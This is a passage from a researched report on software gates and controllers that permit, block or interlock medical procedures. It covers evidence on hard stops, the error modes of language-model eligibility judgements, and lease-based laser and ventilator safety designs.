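Evidence on blocking procedures comes mainly from childbirth, where staff rather than software did the blocking. *Strategies to Prevent Preterm Birth* describes a study of 27 American hospitals and other facilities that wanted fewer elective deliveries before 39 weeks of pregnancy. Each chose one of three approaches. Under a hard stop, staff refused to carry out an early delivery without a medical reason. Under a soft stop, doctors decided for themselves, but a committee of colleagues reviewed any delivery that broke the policy. The third was education alone.

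Across all facilities, elective deliveries at 37 to 39 weeks fell from 9.5% of births in 2007 to 4.3% in 2009. The reduction was twice as large with the hard stop as with the soft stop, and education alone made no statistically significant difference. But the facilities chose their own approach, and those willing to refuse deliveries outright may already have been the most determined to reduce them.

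Another American hard-stop policy required review and approval for deliveries before 39 weeks that had no documented reason. *Reducing unnecessary caesarean sections*, a scoping review of financial and regulatory interventions, reports that the policy had no effect on the number of elective caesareans. The two findings are compatible, because moving a caesarean from week 38 to week 39 doesn't change the total. A system that blocks surgery could likewise postpone operations without preventing any, and if a study ended too early, the delay would look like a reduction.

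*Implementation of Electronic Clinical Decision Support for Radiology Referrals* reports that CT use in a hospital emergency department fell from 44 to 40 scans per 100 visits while staff were being prepared for new referral software. There was no further sustained fall after the software went live. Comparing only the years before and after would have made the software appear responsible for a change that began before anyone used it.

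Software around surgery has mostly targeted the preparations, and neither of the two systems described here decided whether an operation should happen. *A maximum surgical blood ordering schedule* describes a soft stop that appeared when a clinician ordered a blood-matching test for an operation unlikely to need one. Clinicians cancelled 11% of the orders in the first quarter and 6 to 7% later. The hospital found 15 operations delayed for lack of a test before the new schedule and 21 after it, but the number of cases also grew, so the rate rose only slightly, from 0.026% to 0.029%. At two hospitals in Madrid, software generated the preoperative test orders from each patient's characteristics. *EHR-integrated clinical decision support reduces unnecessary preoperative tests* (Danford, 2025) reports less unnecessary testing and lower costs across 228,671 surgical cases.

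A randomised trial at Washington University is testing more advanced software that advises clinicians on how much blood to prepare for surgery. Tundra Space's *Intelligent Clinical Decision Support for Preoperative Blood Management* lists the trial's start as October 2025 and its planned completion as January 2027. Because the software only gives advice, even a good result would not show whether blocks help patients.

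### When hard stops do well

Strom told reporters that hospitals should use hard stops "extremely judiciously", and gave the example of blocking isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, for a pregnant woman. That rule has almost no exceptions, but the warfarin rule had several, including urgent infections and some patients with HIV. The delays arose when it blocked a drug that patients needed. *A systematic review on the effectiveness of implementation strategies* describes South Carolina's policy on early deliveries, which allowed exceptions for listed conditions, such as high blood pressure or a breech baby. A list like this works only if its writers anticipated the patient's condition.

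Hard stops also seem to need a quick way for doctors to get exceptions approved. Rader, Philip and colleagues (2026), whose abstract appears under the unrelated title *Influenza Positivity in Acute Myocardial Infarction Compared With Other Emergency Department Diagnoses*, describe a block on *C. difficile* tests at UMass Memorial Medical Center. The alert linked to a chat group where specialists could approve a test. The block ran only from 7am to 5pm on weekdays, presumably when someone was there to answer. Strom's block, by contrast, relied on a busy doctor remembering to make a phone call. A hospital that wanted to run a block overnight would have to pay for staff to answer requests.

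Keeping blocks rare probably helps as well. Clinicians dismiss up to 95% of ordinary alerts, and according to one study in the Powers review, they accepted its hard stop because it seldom appeared. But the Philadelphia block still failed, even though only 55 of nearly 1,000 clinicians ever triggered it.

Clinicians found ways round hard stops they disliked. Ten studies in the review covered user experience, and three reported poor acceptance. In one, doctors avoided a note template because it forced them to record the purpose of chemotherapy. In another, the researchers suspected that staff were entering false values to stay below the threshold that triggered the block. Hospitals with better results attributed them to involving users early, revising the design several times and responding quickly to complaints, but nobody has tested this by building the same block with and without user involvement.

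False entries would be especially damaging to a gate that relies on the record. A surgeon who knows that the gate permits laser treatment only when reflux lasts more than 500 milliseconds has a reason to overstate a measurement of 480. The gate would then permit the treatment, and doctors who later consult the record would see the wrong number.

### From a drug rule to an AI verdict

The findings about how clinicians respond to blocks probably apply best to AI systems. Clinicians would still be interrupted, forget to follow up and look for workarounds if an AI system did the blocking. A hospital that judged the system by how many procedures it stopped would repeat the mistake in Strom's measure.

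The error rates of fixed drug rules do not apply to AI gates. A drug rule checks whether two named drugs are on a patient's list, which software can do almost perfectly. The four delays happened even though the software had correctly detected the combination. An AI gate could also block a drug that a patient needs, and it could misread the notes or choose the wrong research. But an AI system that interpreted the notes correctly might have identified that the critically ill patient in Philadelphia needed the antibiotic, and allowed the order. It is still an open question whether better recognition of exceptions would outweigh the new errors, and studies of fixed rules cannot settle it.

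Blocking a procedure can also harm a patient more than blocking a drug. A doctor who cannot prescribe one antibiotic can often choose another, but a patient refused an operation may have no equivalent treatment. Waiting a few weeks for varicose vein treatment is usually tolerable, but a patient with a torn retina may lose sight without prompt laser treatment.

The harm from a false block may also take longer to appear. Strom's team could spot a missing antibiotic within days by checking the patient's drug orders. But a patient wrongly refused a vein procedure might develop a leg ulcer a year later and go to a different clinic, so a monthly check of the first hospital's records would miss it.

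## How does the system get from a record and research to a verdict, and where can it err?

A system that permits or blocks procedures needs many more steps than the warfarin rule. It has to find the right patient's record, extract the relevant facts, detect missing information, find research, assess whether the research applies to the patient, and turn the result into a yes or no. A mistake at any of these steps can reverse the verdict.

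Small errors also add up, because most reviews involve several criteria. *CHI-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on healthcare administration, rates a prior authorisation case with six to nine criteria as only moderately difficult. If a system judged each of eight criteria correctly 98% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all eight right for about 85% of patients.

### Three designs

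The simplest design uses fixed rules. Experts turn the guidelines in advance into conditions that software can check, such as reflux of more than 500 milliseconds. The same record always produces the same verdict, and anyone can look up the rule behind it. But the experts have to anticipate every exception, and someone has to rewrite the rules when the research changes.

A statistical model instead learns from past patients and estimates the probability of an outcome. *Development, external validation and integration into clinical workflow of machine learning models* describes models that use British GP records to predict a surgical patient's general fitness and risk of dying within 30 days. Such models can weigh many factors at once, but the decision also depends on whether the patient needs the operation, which a risk estimate doesn't measure.

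A language model can read notes and research papers without anyone coding them first, but its verdicts are the hardest to predict, which is a reason to limit what it decides. *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (2026) describes a system for checking medical bills in which fixed rules check the codes, quantities and forbidden combinations, and a language model judges only whether the doctor's notes support each item. Every version of the rules has a start and end date, so the software can apply the version that was in force at the time.

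A mixed design seems best for procedures too. Checking whether six months have passed since a patient's last dose is simple arithmetic, so there is no reason to leave it to a language model.

### Finding the patient and the facts

A hospital may have two patients with the same name, or one patient whose history is split between two files. If the system opens the wrong patient's file, its verdict will be about someone else, even if every later step works correctly. A split history is harder to notice because everything in the opened file is true of the patient, but an important entry, such as one about a blood thinner, may be in the other file.

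The software can read billing codes or free text in the file. Codes are easier to process, but a doctor may enter one while investigating a disease that the patient turns out not to have. In *Identifying interstitial lung disease with large language models*, Larghero, Schneeweiss and colleagues (2026) studied 309 cancer patients with a code for interstitial lung disease, a group of conditions that often scar the lungs. Two lung specialists determined which patients had it.

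The researchers then compared 12 language models with 20 published rules based on insurance claims. They gave the models the claims, the clinical notes or both. When a model identified the disease, it was right 14.3 percentage points more often than the best rule that did not need specialists' codes. All 309 patients had a code for the disease, so the study tests how well software weeds out false codes but cannot show how many patients had the disease without a code.

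Software can also make errors when it extracts data from free text. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* tested a model that turned radiotherapy notes into structured data in about 16 seconds per note. In the final test, 83.8% of its values matched the hospital's routine data and 8.6% contradicted them. But a manual check found that about 7.5% of the routine data were inaccurate. Some of the model's apparent mistakes were therefore probably correct, and a hospital that tests software against its own data may count correct readings as errors.

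An average also doesn't show which values were wrong. Getting a patient's age wrong by a year rarely changes a decision, but missing the word "no" can. The radiologist James Webb believes this happened to his patient under WISeR.

### Outdated and missing entries

Some entries stay in a patient's record after they have stopped being true or useful. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined the 101,492 drug allergy alerts that prescribers received at a large Alabama hospital in 2023. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. In 52% of cases, the patient had already received the same drug after staff recorded the allergy.

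Many of these patients could presumably tolerate the drug, although a record of a dose doesn't show how the patient reacted. Some overrides were probably reflexive, as Masud and colleagues acknowledge. Prescribers could dismiss these alerts, but a system that blocked orders based on the same entries would have stopped them about 100,000 times in one year at one hospital.

Missing entries can cause the opposite error. Seo, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models*, gave six language models South Korea's coverage rules for cancer drugs and 222 invented cases. A third of the cases met every condition, a third clearly broke at least one, and a third lacked information needed to decide. The rules cover topotecan for recurrent cervical cancer as a second treatment but not as a first, so if a case doesn't include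 whether the drug would be the first or second treatment, the correct answer is "undeterminable".

The models recognised 93 to 99% of the eligible cases and 86 to 97% of the ineligible ones, but only 45 to 70% of those that could not be decided because a fact was missing. Across all six models, 188 of the 196 mistakes on these incomplete cases were answers of "eligible", as if the missing fact were favourable. If the models were used to permit or block procedures, these answers would be false permits. GPT-5.4, the worst performer, would have cleared half of the patients whose records could not support a decision.

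Telling the models to check each condition step by step made no significant difference. The task is harder because some gaps in a case are harmless. Specialists who reviewed the test pointed out that certain palliative treatments are only for recurrent or metastatic cancer, so a reader can safely infer that the cancer is one or the other when the case doesn't say so. A good system has to make inferences like this without guessing at other missing facts.

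Newer models may do better, but all six shared this weakness. The cases were also tidy lists of facts, so real notes could be harder.

### Choosing the research

A language model that answers from memory can cite papers that do not exist. *Auditable medical AI in surgery* describes how a New York court penalised lawyers in 2023 for filing AI-generated citations that nobody could verify. The usual remedy is to have the model search a library of approved documents and answer from what it finds.

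This makes sources easier to check, but the model can still draw unjustified conclusions from them. Mastari cites an experiment, not yet peer reviewed, on breast cancer decisions. Searching a library did not reduce unjustified inferences, but adding a separate check on whether the evidence was strong enough for each claim reduced unsupported claims. A model may also fail to search. When Seo and colleagues gave their models web access, none used it in more than 3.2% of cases.

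The research stored in the system goes out of date. A journal can retract a paper after the system has stored it, so the software should check for a retraction every time it relies on the paper. Outdated guidelines are harder to detect, because a medical society may issue new advice without declaring the old advice wrong. Mastari illustrates an age limit that accepts only guidelines less than five years old, but such a limit can exclude old findings that are still correct and admit new documents that repeat old advice.

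### Does the research apply to this patient?

Fixed rules can apply a finding too broadly. In Alabama, only 9.7% of the allergy alerts concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list. The rest concerned a related drug, such as codeine for a patient with a morphine allergy. Some of these drugs were only remotely related, and the software could flag furosemide, a diuretic, because the patient's list included the antibiotic Bactrim.

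Language models may rely on irrelevant facts instead. Wu, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026), in *Disparities in AI‐Based Prior Authorization for Head and Neck Reconstruction*, asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to act as an insurer's reviewer for patients losing part of the tongue to cancer. It could approve a free flap, in which surgeons rebuild the tongue with tissue from the forearm, or a simpler and cheaper skin graft. The researchers kept the medical facts the same and varied only personal details, such as age, race, postcode and drug use.

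GPT-4o chose the flap in 73% of runs for a 30-year-old Asian man and in 30% for a 30-year-old Black man. Its explanations for these patients did not mention race. The model cited poor wound healing as a reason for the flap in some patients and for the graft in others. Each explanation would probably have seemed reasonable on its own, and the disparity appeared only when the researchers compared many patients.

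The researchers had deliberately left out the tumour details that surgeons use to make this choice. When they added those details, along with a statement that the flap should give better function, the model chose the flap at least 98% of the time across the combinations of race, age, sex and wealth. For patients who used illicit drugs, it chose the flap only 60% of the time. Because the added statement almost told the model which option to choose, the effect of the tumour details alone is unclear. A gate is probably most likely to discriminate where the research doesn't settle the choice, since irrelevant details can then change the decision.

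### From a probability to a yes or no

A statistical model produces a number, so its designers have to set and validate a cut-off. The effect of the cut-off shows in the British models, which researchers tested on more than 178,000 patients. Of the patients the software classed as lower-risk, 95% were, but it identified only 69% of all lower-risk patients. A gate that cleared only this group would rarely clear a high-risk patient, but it would hold up 31 of every 100 lower-risk patients.

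The predicted risk can also be wrong at a particular hospital. The British models were good at telling which patients were more likely to die after surgery, but they needed adjusting for each hospital before the predicted risks were accurate. Suppose a gate blocks operations with a predicted risk above 5%, and at one hospital the model doubles every patient's true risk. A patient with a 3% risk would get a score of 6%, and the gate would wrongly block the operation.

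Language models can give a verdict directly, but it may change from one run to the next. GPT-4o chose the flap for the same 60-year-old Black man in 44 of 100 runs. If such a model controlled approval, a surgeon could resubmit a request until it was approved. The models in the Korean test varied much less between runs, probably because they had written rules to follow, but they consistently misjudged the incomplete cases.

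### An example: lasers after isotretinoin

Many patients who take isotretinoin for acne also want laser treatment for their scars. Doctors have traditionally told them to wait 6 to 12 months after the last dose, for fear of abnormal scarring. *Isotretinoin and Timing of Procedural Interventions* (2017), a review by an expert panel, traces this advice to three small case series from the mid-1980s. *Use of oral retinoids in the perioperative period by surgical specialty* (Truax, Hendrixson and colleagues, 2025) describes early reports of nine patients who developed keloids (raised scars that spread beyond the wound) after argon laser treatment or dermabrasion, which sands down the skin.

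The 2017 panel examined 32 publications covering 1,485 procedures. For patients on isotretinoin, it found too little evidence to justify delaying laser hair removal or treatment with fractional lasers, which treat tiny spots and leave the skin between them intact. It still advised against using fully ablative lasers, which remove the whole surface of the treated area, on these patients.

Later reviews broadly agree. *Keloid Formation and Any Skin Complications in Patients Treated With Isotretinoin* (Latifaltojar, Pour Mohammad and Goodarzi, 2024) reached the same conclusions about these lasers from 34 studies with 1,563 patients. *Examining the safety of dermatological and surgical procedures* (Ghali, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) concludes that routine postponement may be unnecessary for many patients, and calls for more research on people with darker skin and people prone to abnormal scars.

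The table shows what a gate would do for a patient who is still taking isotretinoin.

| Planned treatment | Old six-month rule | Updated rule | Updated rule, but the record omits the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser hair removal | Block | Permit | Permit |
| Fractional laser | Block | Permit | Permit |
| Fully ablative laser | Block | Block | Permit |

On current evidence, the old rule wrongly blocks the procedures in the first two rows. A course of isotretinoin typically lasts 15 to 20 weeks, so under the old rule a patient who wanted fractional laser treatment at the start would wait around ten months. The updated rule avoids this delay. If the record omits the drug, the gate still gives the right answer for hair removal and fractional lasers, but only by luck. It also wrongly permits the fully ablative laser.

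The system could easily miss isotretinoin. A dermatologist at another clinic may have prescribed it, or the note may use a brand name, such as Roaccutane. Software that checks only current medicines would also miss a course that ended last month. American pharmacies can dispense isotretinoin only through a restricted programme called iPLEDGE, so a record of it should exist, but the laser clinic may not have it. If the clinic's record doesn't mention the drug, the gate should treat its use as unknown, and a nurse can ask the patient.

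Even with a complete record, the gate might apply the wrong version of the rule. In its American drug label, *ISOTRETINOIN capsules, for oral use* (2026), Upsher-Smith still tells doctors to warn patients against laser resurfacing during treatment and for at least six months afterwards. The label took effect in February 2026, although its text dates from 2022. A system that ranked the newest document first would follow this label over the 2017 review, and a five-year limit on the age of sources would exclude the review.

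Keyword matching can also produce the wrong verdict. The isotretinoin label's warning covers waxing and laser resurfacing but not laser hair removal, so software that searched it for "laser" could block a treatment outside the warning. The Brazilian Society of Dermatology's *Consensus on the use of oral isotretinoin in dermatology* lists ablative fractional lasers as safe and ablative lasers as not recommended, so software that searched only for "ablative" could reach either verdict.

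### When the evidence is insufficient

Suppose a patient finished isotretinoin two months ago and wants fully ablative treatment. Latifaltojar and colleagues call for more studies to establish a safe interval, so neither permitting nor blocking the treatment has much support. A gate needs a third verdict for such cases, "evidence insufficient, refer to a human".

Their review describes only 19 patients who had conventional full-face ablative treatment during or after a course of the drug. Fourteen developed dark patches that later faded, and the review lists no permanent scars. This is weak reassurance, because even if the true risk of a permanent scar were 15%, there would be about a one in 20 chance of seeing none in 19 patients. The review also found no permanent harm in 99 patients who had laser hair removal, but by the same calculation the true risk could still be about 3%. It excluded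 case reports and studies with fewer than five patients, where rare complications often first appear.

A shortage of studies is weak evidence against a treatment. Researchers may never have tested it because the disease is rare or nobody would pay for a trial. If the system permitted only treatments supported by research, many patients with rare conditions would be denied care. But it would permit almost anything new if it blocked only treatments with proven harms. The system therefore has to distinguish between studies that found harm and an absence of studies.

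A system that strictly blocks procedures could prevent the research that would correct its rules. The six-month rule lost support because some doctors treated patients who were taking isotretinoin, and others then studied the results. If every laser had enforced the rule since the 1980s, most of those studies could not have happened.

The third answer is more useful when it comes with a reason. The billing software in *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* returns one result when a note lacks a required fact and another when the software has no reliable rule or assessment to apply. Different people can resolve these problems. A nurse can ask about a missing drug history, but if there is no research, the surgeon and patient have to weigh the uncertainty. A conflict between a drug label and later reviews should go to whoever maintains the rules.

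The format used in *CHI-Bench* would help all of them. For each criterion, it records the exact wording, the policy section and version, and the relevant facts from the patient's chart.

Referrals take time, so a gate that refers too many patients causes delays. *Auditable medical AI in surgery* cites a test in which models with incomplete information sometimes refused to answer when they should have answered, and sometimes concluded too early. In the Korean test, overconfidence was much more common than excessive caution. Models guessed at missing information in 196 of the 235 errors, and claimed uncertainty about a clear case in only 19.

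Asking a language model whether it has enough information is therefore a poor safeguard. Ordinary code can check that the required facts are present before the case goes to the model. For isotretinoin, the request form could have a field for the date of the last dose, with "never taken" and "unknown" as alternatives, and the code could send every "unknown" to a nurse.

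## How can one controller safely enable and stop a surgical laser?

Once a gate has permitted or blocked a procedure, a controller has to switch the equipment on and off. Engineers have studied this problem closely for laser surgery on the windpipe, where a badly timed switch can start a fire or suffocate the patient. They assume that the patient should have the operation, so their work is evidence about controlling devices but not about medical judgement.

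During the operation, the patient is under anaesthetic and a ventilator supplies oxygen. If the laser fires while the windpipe is full of oxygen-rich gas, the windpipe can catch fire. The ventilator therefore has to pause first, but a long pause starves the patient of oxygen. *Dependability enhancing mechanisms for integrated clinical environments* warns that staff can forget to turn the oxygen down, which may cause a fire, or to turn it back up, which may kill the patient.

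### Why "off" is not always safe

A device's safe state is the condition it returns to when it loses permission, power or communication. For a laser, that state is off, but a ventilator has to keep running. If a controller responded to a fault by switching off every device in the room, it would prevent a fire but also suffocate the patient by stopping the ventilator.

Some devices need a safe state between on and off. *Distributed Real-Time Emulation of Formally-Defined Patterns for Safe Medical Device Control* (Sun and Meseguer, 2010) describes a controller for a pacemaker, which some patients need for every heartbeat. The controller limits how long the pacemaker can run at a stressful 90 to 120 beats a minute and defaults to 80. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (Kilmer, Henrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that cuts tumours out of model kidneys.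 If an assistant disconnects the robot from its software, the arms hold their position, presumably because a limp arm could push its tool into the tissue.

Designers therefore have to choose a safe state for each device and the order in which the devices reach those states. A ventilator that restarted before the laser had shut down could cause the fire that pausing it was meant to prevent.

### Connecting the devices

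The laser and the ventilator may come from different manufacturers, so they need a common way to exchange readings and commands. The Integrated Clinical Environment (ICE) specifies one. *On Line Service Composition in the Integrated Clinical Environment* describes its main parts. Each device has an interface that presents a model of what the device can measure and do. A network controller carries readings and commands between the devices and the supervisor, or central controller.

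The supervisor would run the rules for airway lasers as one application and the rules for pain pumps as another. Designers would also want a log of every reading and command, so that investigators could see after a fire whether the ventilator had paused.

Researchers have been trying to build such systems for about 20 years. According to *Unified Open Hardware Platform for Digital X-Ray Devices*, the American Medical Device Plug-and-Play programme opened a laboratory in 2006 to test connected devices, and set out to develop an open-source version of ICE called OpenICE. A German project, OR.NET, had similar aims.

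ICE connects the equipment around a single patient. Its supervisor is central only within one operating room, a much smaller scope than that of a controller that enables lasers across many hospitals.

### Permission that expires

Tan, Wang and colleagues designed a way to coordinate the laser and the ventilator over a wireless network that can lose any message. They describe it in *A Lease based Hybrid Design Pattern for Proper-Temporal-Embedding of Wireless CPS Interlocking*, where "CPS" stands for cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical equipment.

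Their rules require the ventilator to pause at least three seconds before the laser fires and to stay paused for at least 1.5 seconds after the laser stops. Neither the pause nor the firing may last more than a minute. The controller uses a clock to time the gap before firing because, as Tan and colleagues explain, it is impractical to measure oxygen in the windpipe instantly and without error.

When the surgeon requests the laser, the supervisor checks that a sensor shows the patient's blood oxygen above 92%. It then signals the ventilator to pause, waits for confirmation, and gives the laser permission to fire. It withdraws permission in reverse order, starting with the laser. The surgeon can stop the laser at any time, and the supervisor can stop it if the patient's oxygen falls too low.

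A lost message could be fatal if the ventilator had to wait for an instruction to restart. Each permission is therefore a lease with a timer inside the device. When the timer runs out, the laser shuts down or the ventilator restarts, even if no message has arrived.

Leases come from file storage and databases, where software can often recover from a failure by returning to a saved state. *Guaranteeing Proper-Temporal-Embedding Safety Rules in Wireless CPS*, an earlier version of the work by Tan, Wang and colleagues, points out that nobody can restore a dead patient this way. The timers therefore have to prevent the harm.

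### A worked example

The table shows what happens if the wireless link fails just after the laser receives its lease and neither device gets another message. It uses the settings Tan and colleagues chose for airway surgery and assumes that the earlier messages arrived instantly.

| Seconds after the request | Ventilator | Laser |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Running, starts a 3-second countdown | Off, starts a 10-second countdown |
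| 3 | Pauses | Off |
| 10 | Paused | Starts firing |
| 30 | Paused | Timer ends the firing, shutdown begins |
| 31.5 | Paused | Off |
| 38 | Timer ends the lease, restart begins | Off |
| 44 | Running | Off |

The laser fires seven seconds after the ventilator pauses, and the ventilator restarts 12.5 seconds after the laser is off. The patient goes 41 seconds without ventilation, within the one-minute limit.

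The order holds because the settings satisfy seven conditions. Three of them do most of the work:

- The laser's countdown must be longer than the ventilator's countdown plus the required gap. Here, 10 seconds is more than 3 + 3.
- The ventilator's countdown and pause must outlast the laser's whole cycle, even if the laser gets its permission three seconds late. The ventilator's total is 3 + 35 = 38 seconds, and the laser's is 3 + 10 + 20 + 1.5 = 34.5.
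- The ventilator's restart must take longer than the required gap after firing. Here, 6 seconds is more than 1.5.

The other four require every setting to be positive and every wait, request and lease to fit within the ventilator's 44-second cycle.

A small change to one device can break these conditions. If the laser's manufacturer increased the firing time from 20 to 30 seconds, a laser that received permission late could still be shutting down at 44.5 seconds, half a second after the ventilator had restarted. Whoever updates one device therefore has to check the settings of the others.

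Leases protect the patient but cause some unnecessary waiting. If the surgeon stopped after five seconds of firing, the ventilator could restart about 22 seconds after the original request if the messages got through, but it would stay paused until 44 seconds if they were lost.

### Tests with lost messages

Tan and colleagues tested the design with three computers simulating the supervisor, the ventilator and the laser. A volunteer wore a real oxygen sensor and breathed in time with a display, while a Wi-Fi transmitter two metres from the supervisor interfered with the messages. In two half-hour trials, the simulated laser fired 38 times and the system broke none of the timing rules. In two trials without leases, the laser fired 23 times and the system broke the rules seven times.

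The run of 38 is weak evidence by itself, because a design that failed 7% of the time would have about a one in 16 chance of the same result. Tan and colleagues' mathematical proof is more convincing. It shows that if the settings meet all seven conditions, no pattern of lost messages can make the system break the rules.

A separate proof shows that the system remains usable, since a laser that never fired would also satisfy every rule. As long as some messages from the laser reach the supervisor, the surgeon keeps getting chances to request the laser, and all the devices return to their starting states within a fixed time.

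The researchers also compared leases with an earlier design by Kim and colleagues, in which the supervisor contacts every device at regular intervals. Each message includes a plan for the next few intervals in case the link fails. Under such a plan, the laser might fire for two more intervals and then stop, while the ventilator stays paused for four.

In simulations with 50-millisecond intervals, both designs followed the rules. When the network lost at most 5% of messages, the lease design granted the surgeon's request within 44 milliseconds, while the regular-contact design took at least 100 milliseconds. When the network lost half the messages, a lost message could prolong a pause by up to 31 seconds with leases, but by less than 0.7 seconds with regular contact. These figures cover both the airway system and a laboratory rig with the same structure.

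For a patient who is not breathing, avoiding an extra 31 seconds surely matters more than saving a fraction of a second at the start. Regular contact therefore looks better for airway surgery wherever the network is unreliable. But with 12 pairs of devices on one wireless channel, its traffic used up to 92% of the capacity, while leases used less than 6%. A hospital could avoid much of this problem by giving each operating room its own supervisor and connecting the devices by cable.

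### Turning a guideline into a model

The lease design starts from rules that engineers have already written as exact times. Medical guidelines are less exact, so someone has to translate them before a machine can enforce them. *Design Verifiably Correct Model Patterns to Facilitate Modeling Medical Best Practice Guidelines* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2018) translates them into statecharts, diagrams that show a system's possible states and the events that move it between them. Hospital handbooks often contain similar flowcharts, which should make statecharts easier for doctors to follow.

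Doctors can run a statechart as a simulation and check that it matches the guideline. Software then converts the statechart into a form that a model checker can analyse. The model checker searches the possible sequences of events for one that breaks a stated rule, so it can find sequences that nobody thought to simulate.

Guo and colleagues modelled a simplified airway operation with two rules. The laser and the ventilator must never be on together, and the patient's blood oxygen must not fall below 95%. The model checker found that both devices could be on at once. When the oxygen level fell, the ventilator switched itself on and sent the laser a message to stop, but the message never arrived.

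The mistake occurred because the modelling software ran the charts in a fixed order of priority, and a lower-priority chart could not send a message to a higher-priority one. The diagram did include the instruction to stop the laser, so a doctor reading it could easily have missed the problem. Guo and colleagues added a queue that held messages and delivered them in an extra cycle. The corrected model satisfied both rules, whichever device had priority.

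A guideline may also leave some choices open. In Guo and colleagues' example of chronic cough, a chest X-ray must come before a sputum test and a bronchoscopy (an examination of the airways with a camera), but the doctor can do those two in either order. Software that required one order would wrongly block doctors who chose the other. The design by Guo and colleagues lets users change the order without rewriting the model.

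Model checking suits a controller because a controller has a limited number of states. The method could not search every note and research paper a language model might read, so a hospital would have to test the AI's medical judgement another way.

### The opioid pump

Opioids can slow or stop a patient's breathing, so a supervisor connected to a breathing monitor could stop a pain pump when breathing weakened. Sun and Meseguer's simpler pump controller has no breathing sensor and passes on the patient's requests only if they stay within set limits. Each extra dose can last at most 30 seconds, doses must be at least 10 seconds apart, and the patient can have at most three in three minutes.

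The researchers connected the controller to a real syringe pump, requested doses continuously, and weighed the liquid that came out. The limits held during that run. No patient took part, and the researchers chose flow rates that would show up clearly on the scale.

The design assumes that the background flow is harmless and that only frequent extra doses can cause an overdose. But a patient unusually sensitive to opioids could stop breathing without exceeding the limits. A breathing monitor would help, but it would sometimes stop the pump because a sensor had slipped. That is probably acceptable, since a false alarm interrupts pain relief for a while, and a missed breathing problem could kill the patient.

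Sun and Meseguer left the loss of the network connection for later work. If the pump continued with its last command, losing the connection during an extra dose could keep the drug flowing at the higher rate. A lease would solve this by returning the pump to its background rate, or stopping it, when the timer ran out.

### What the proof leaves out

A formal proof covers only the rules that someone wrote down. Guo and colleagues' rule is that the laser and the ventilator must not be on together, which doesn't account for the oxygen left in the windpipe after the ventilator stops. Their model delays the laser by one step of the program, whereas Tan and colleagues require three seconds. A laser that fired a moment after the ventilator stopped would satisfy Guo and colleagues' rule but could still start a fire.

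The medical numbers can also be wrong. To keep their model simple, Guo and colleagues assume that blood oxygen falls by one percentage point for every second without ventilation. Under Tan and colleagues' settings, the ventilator pauses three seconds after the request. If a patient's oxygen started at 100% and fell at Guo and colleagues' rate, it would reach the 92% threshold 11 seconds after the request, when the laser had been firing for only one second.

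The supervisor would then send messages to stop the laser and restart the ventilator. If these messages were lost, the ventilator would stay paused until the 44-second mark, when the patient's oxygen would be down to 59%. The system would still have met every timing rule. Real patients may lose oxygen much more slowly, but the proof would be equally valid for a patient who could not survive the pause. An anaesthetist has to decide whether the time limits suit the patient.

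The proof also doesn't cover false sensor readings. If the oxygen sensor stuck at 98%, the supervisor would keep approving the laser while the patient's oxygen fell. The leases would limit the damage, because their timers restart the ventilator whatever the sensor shows. If the sensor read too low, the supervisor would needlessly block the laser from starting or stop it in the middle of a cut.

The proof also assumes that the equipment responds correctly when its timers expire. A laser with a faulty switch could keep firing after its lease had expired. Tan and colleagues allow for messages that are lost or arrive damaged, but not for forged messages that look genuine.

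Computers also take time to act, which Sun and Meseguer's mathematical model leaves out. When they ran it with a simulated pacemaker, the delays were mostly under 0.1 seconds and almost never more than 0.2. Delays that short would make little difference to a three-second gap but could matter for a device that has to respond to each heartbeat.

### Refusing to start and stopping midway

A controller needs a stronger reason to stop an operation than to prevent it from starting. Before the laser fires, the ventilator is running and the surgeon has not cut anything, so refusing to enable the laser mainly delays the operation. Stopping midway can leave the surgeon with a half-removed growth or a bleeding vessel.

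The lease design interrupts surgeons fairly often. In Tan and colleagues' trials, the timer ended eight of the 38 firings. In one trial, the simulated surgeon's intended firing time averaged 18 seconds, and the limit was 20. Because the intended times varied around that average, about a third would have exceeded the limit. A real surgeon could plan around a known limit, especially with a visible countdown, but would still have to wait at least ten seconds before firing again.

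Tan and colleagues use the same approval condition to start the laser and to keep it running. This makes sense for blood oxygen, which can become dangerous within seconds. The condition should not include a gate's verdict on whether the patient should have the operation. A patient's suitability rarely changes during a 20-second firing, but the laser could switch off in the middle of a cut because a server failed, someone updated the rules, or a language model gave a different answer when it ran again, as GPT-4o did in the tongue cancer study.

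A safer design would obtain the verdict before the anaesthetic and store it in the operating room, with an expiry time well after the expected end of the operation. The local supervisor would then grant leases of a few seconds based on the patient's oxygen and the state of the ventilator. If the hospital lost contact with the gate, operations under way could continue, and only patients whose operations had not started would have to wait. If new information about the patient's suitability arrived during surgery, the system could warn the surgeon and leave the laser on.

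Kilmer and colleagues' kidney robot divides control in a similar way, with four layers of interlocks. A human supervisor approves every planned cut before the robot moves. Software limits the cutting speed to 2 millimetres a second, which gives the supervisor about three seconds to react before the tool crosses a 6-millimetre margin of healthy tissue. The supervisor can also stop the arms within hundredths of a second with a command that bypasses the planning software. An assistant can disconnect the arms from outside control or unplug the cutting tool.

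The researchers regard the supervisor's approval of each plan as the main protection against unwanted cuts. Over eight operations on model kidneys, the robot made 77 cuts and the supervisor sent back 20 plans, or about one in five, usually when the software's picture of the kidney did not match what the supervisor saw. All eight operations removed the whole tumour without cutting into it, and none needed an emergency stop.

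A simpler version of the robot scanned the kidney only once, at the start. In three attempts it cut into the tumour, and the supervisor stopped the fourth when the cutting tool came too close to the suction gripper. The scan no longer matched the tissue, which had stretched and moved, so the initial approval gave little protection later.

Repeated checks take time. Of two operations on copies of the same kidney, one had a single rejected plan and lasted about 10 minutes, while the other had eight and lasted nearly 18 minutes, although problems with the gripper may explain part of the difference. The delay did no harm because the model kidneys had no blood supply. In a real operation, surgeons often clamp the kidney's blood vessels while they remove the tumour, and each rejected plan would leave the kidney without blood for longer.

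## What goes wrong when treatment depends on one system?

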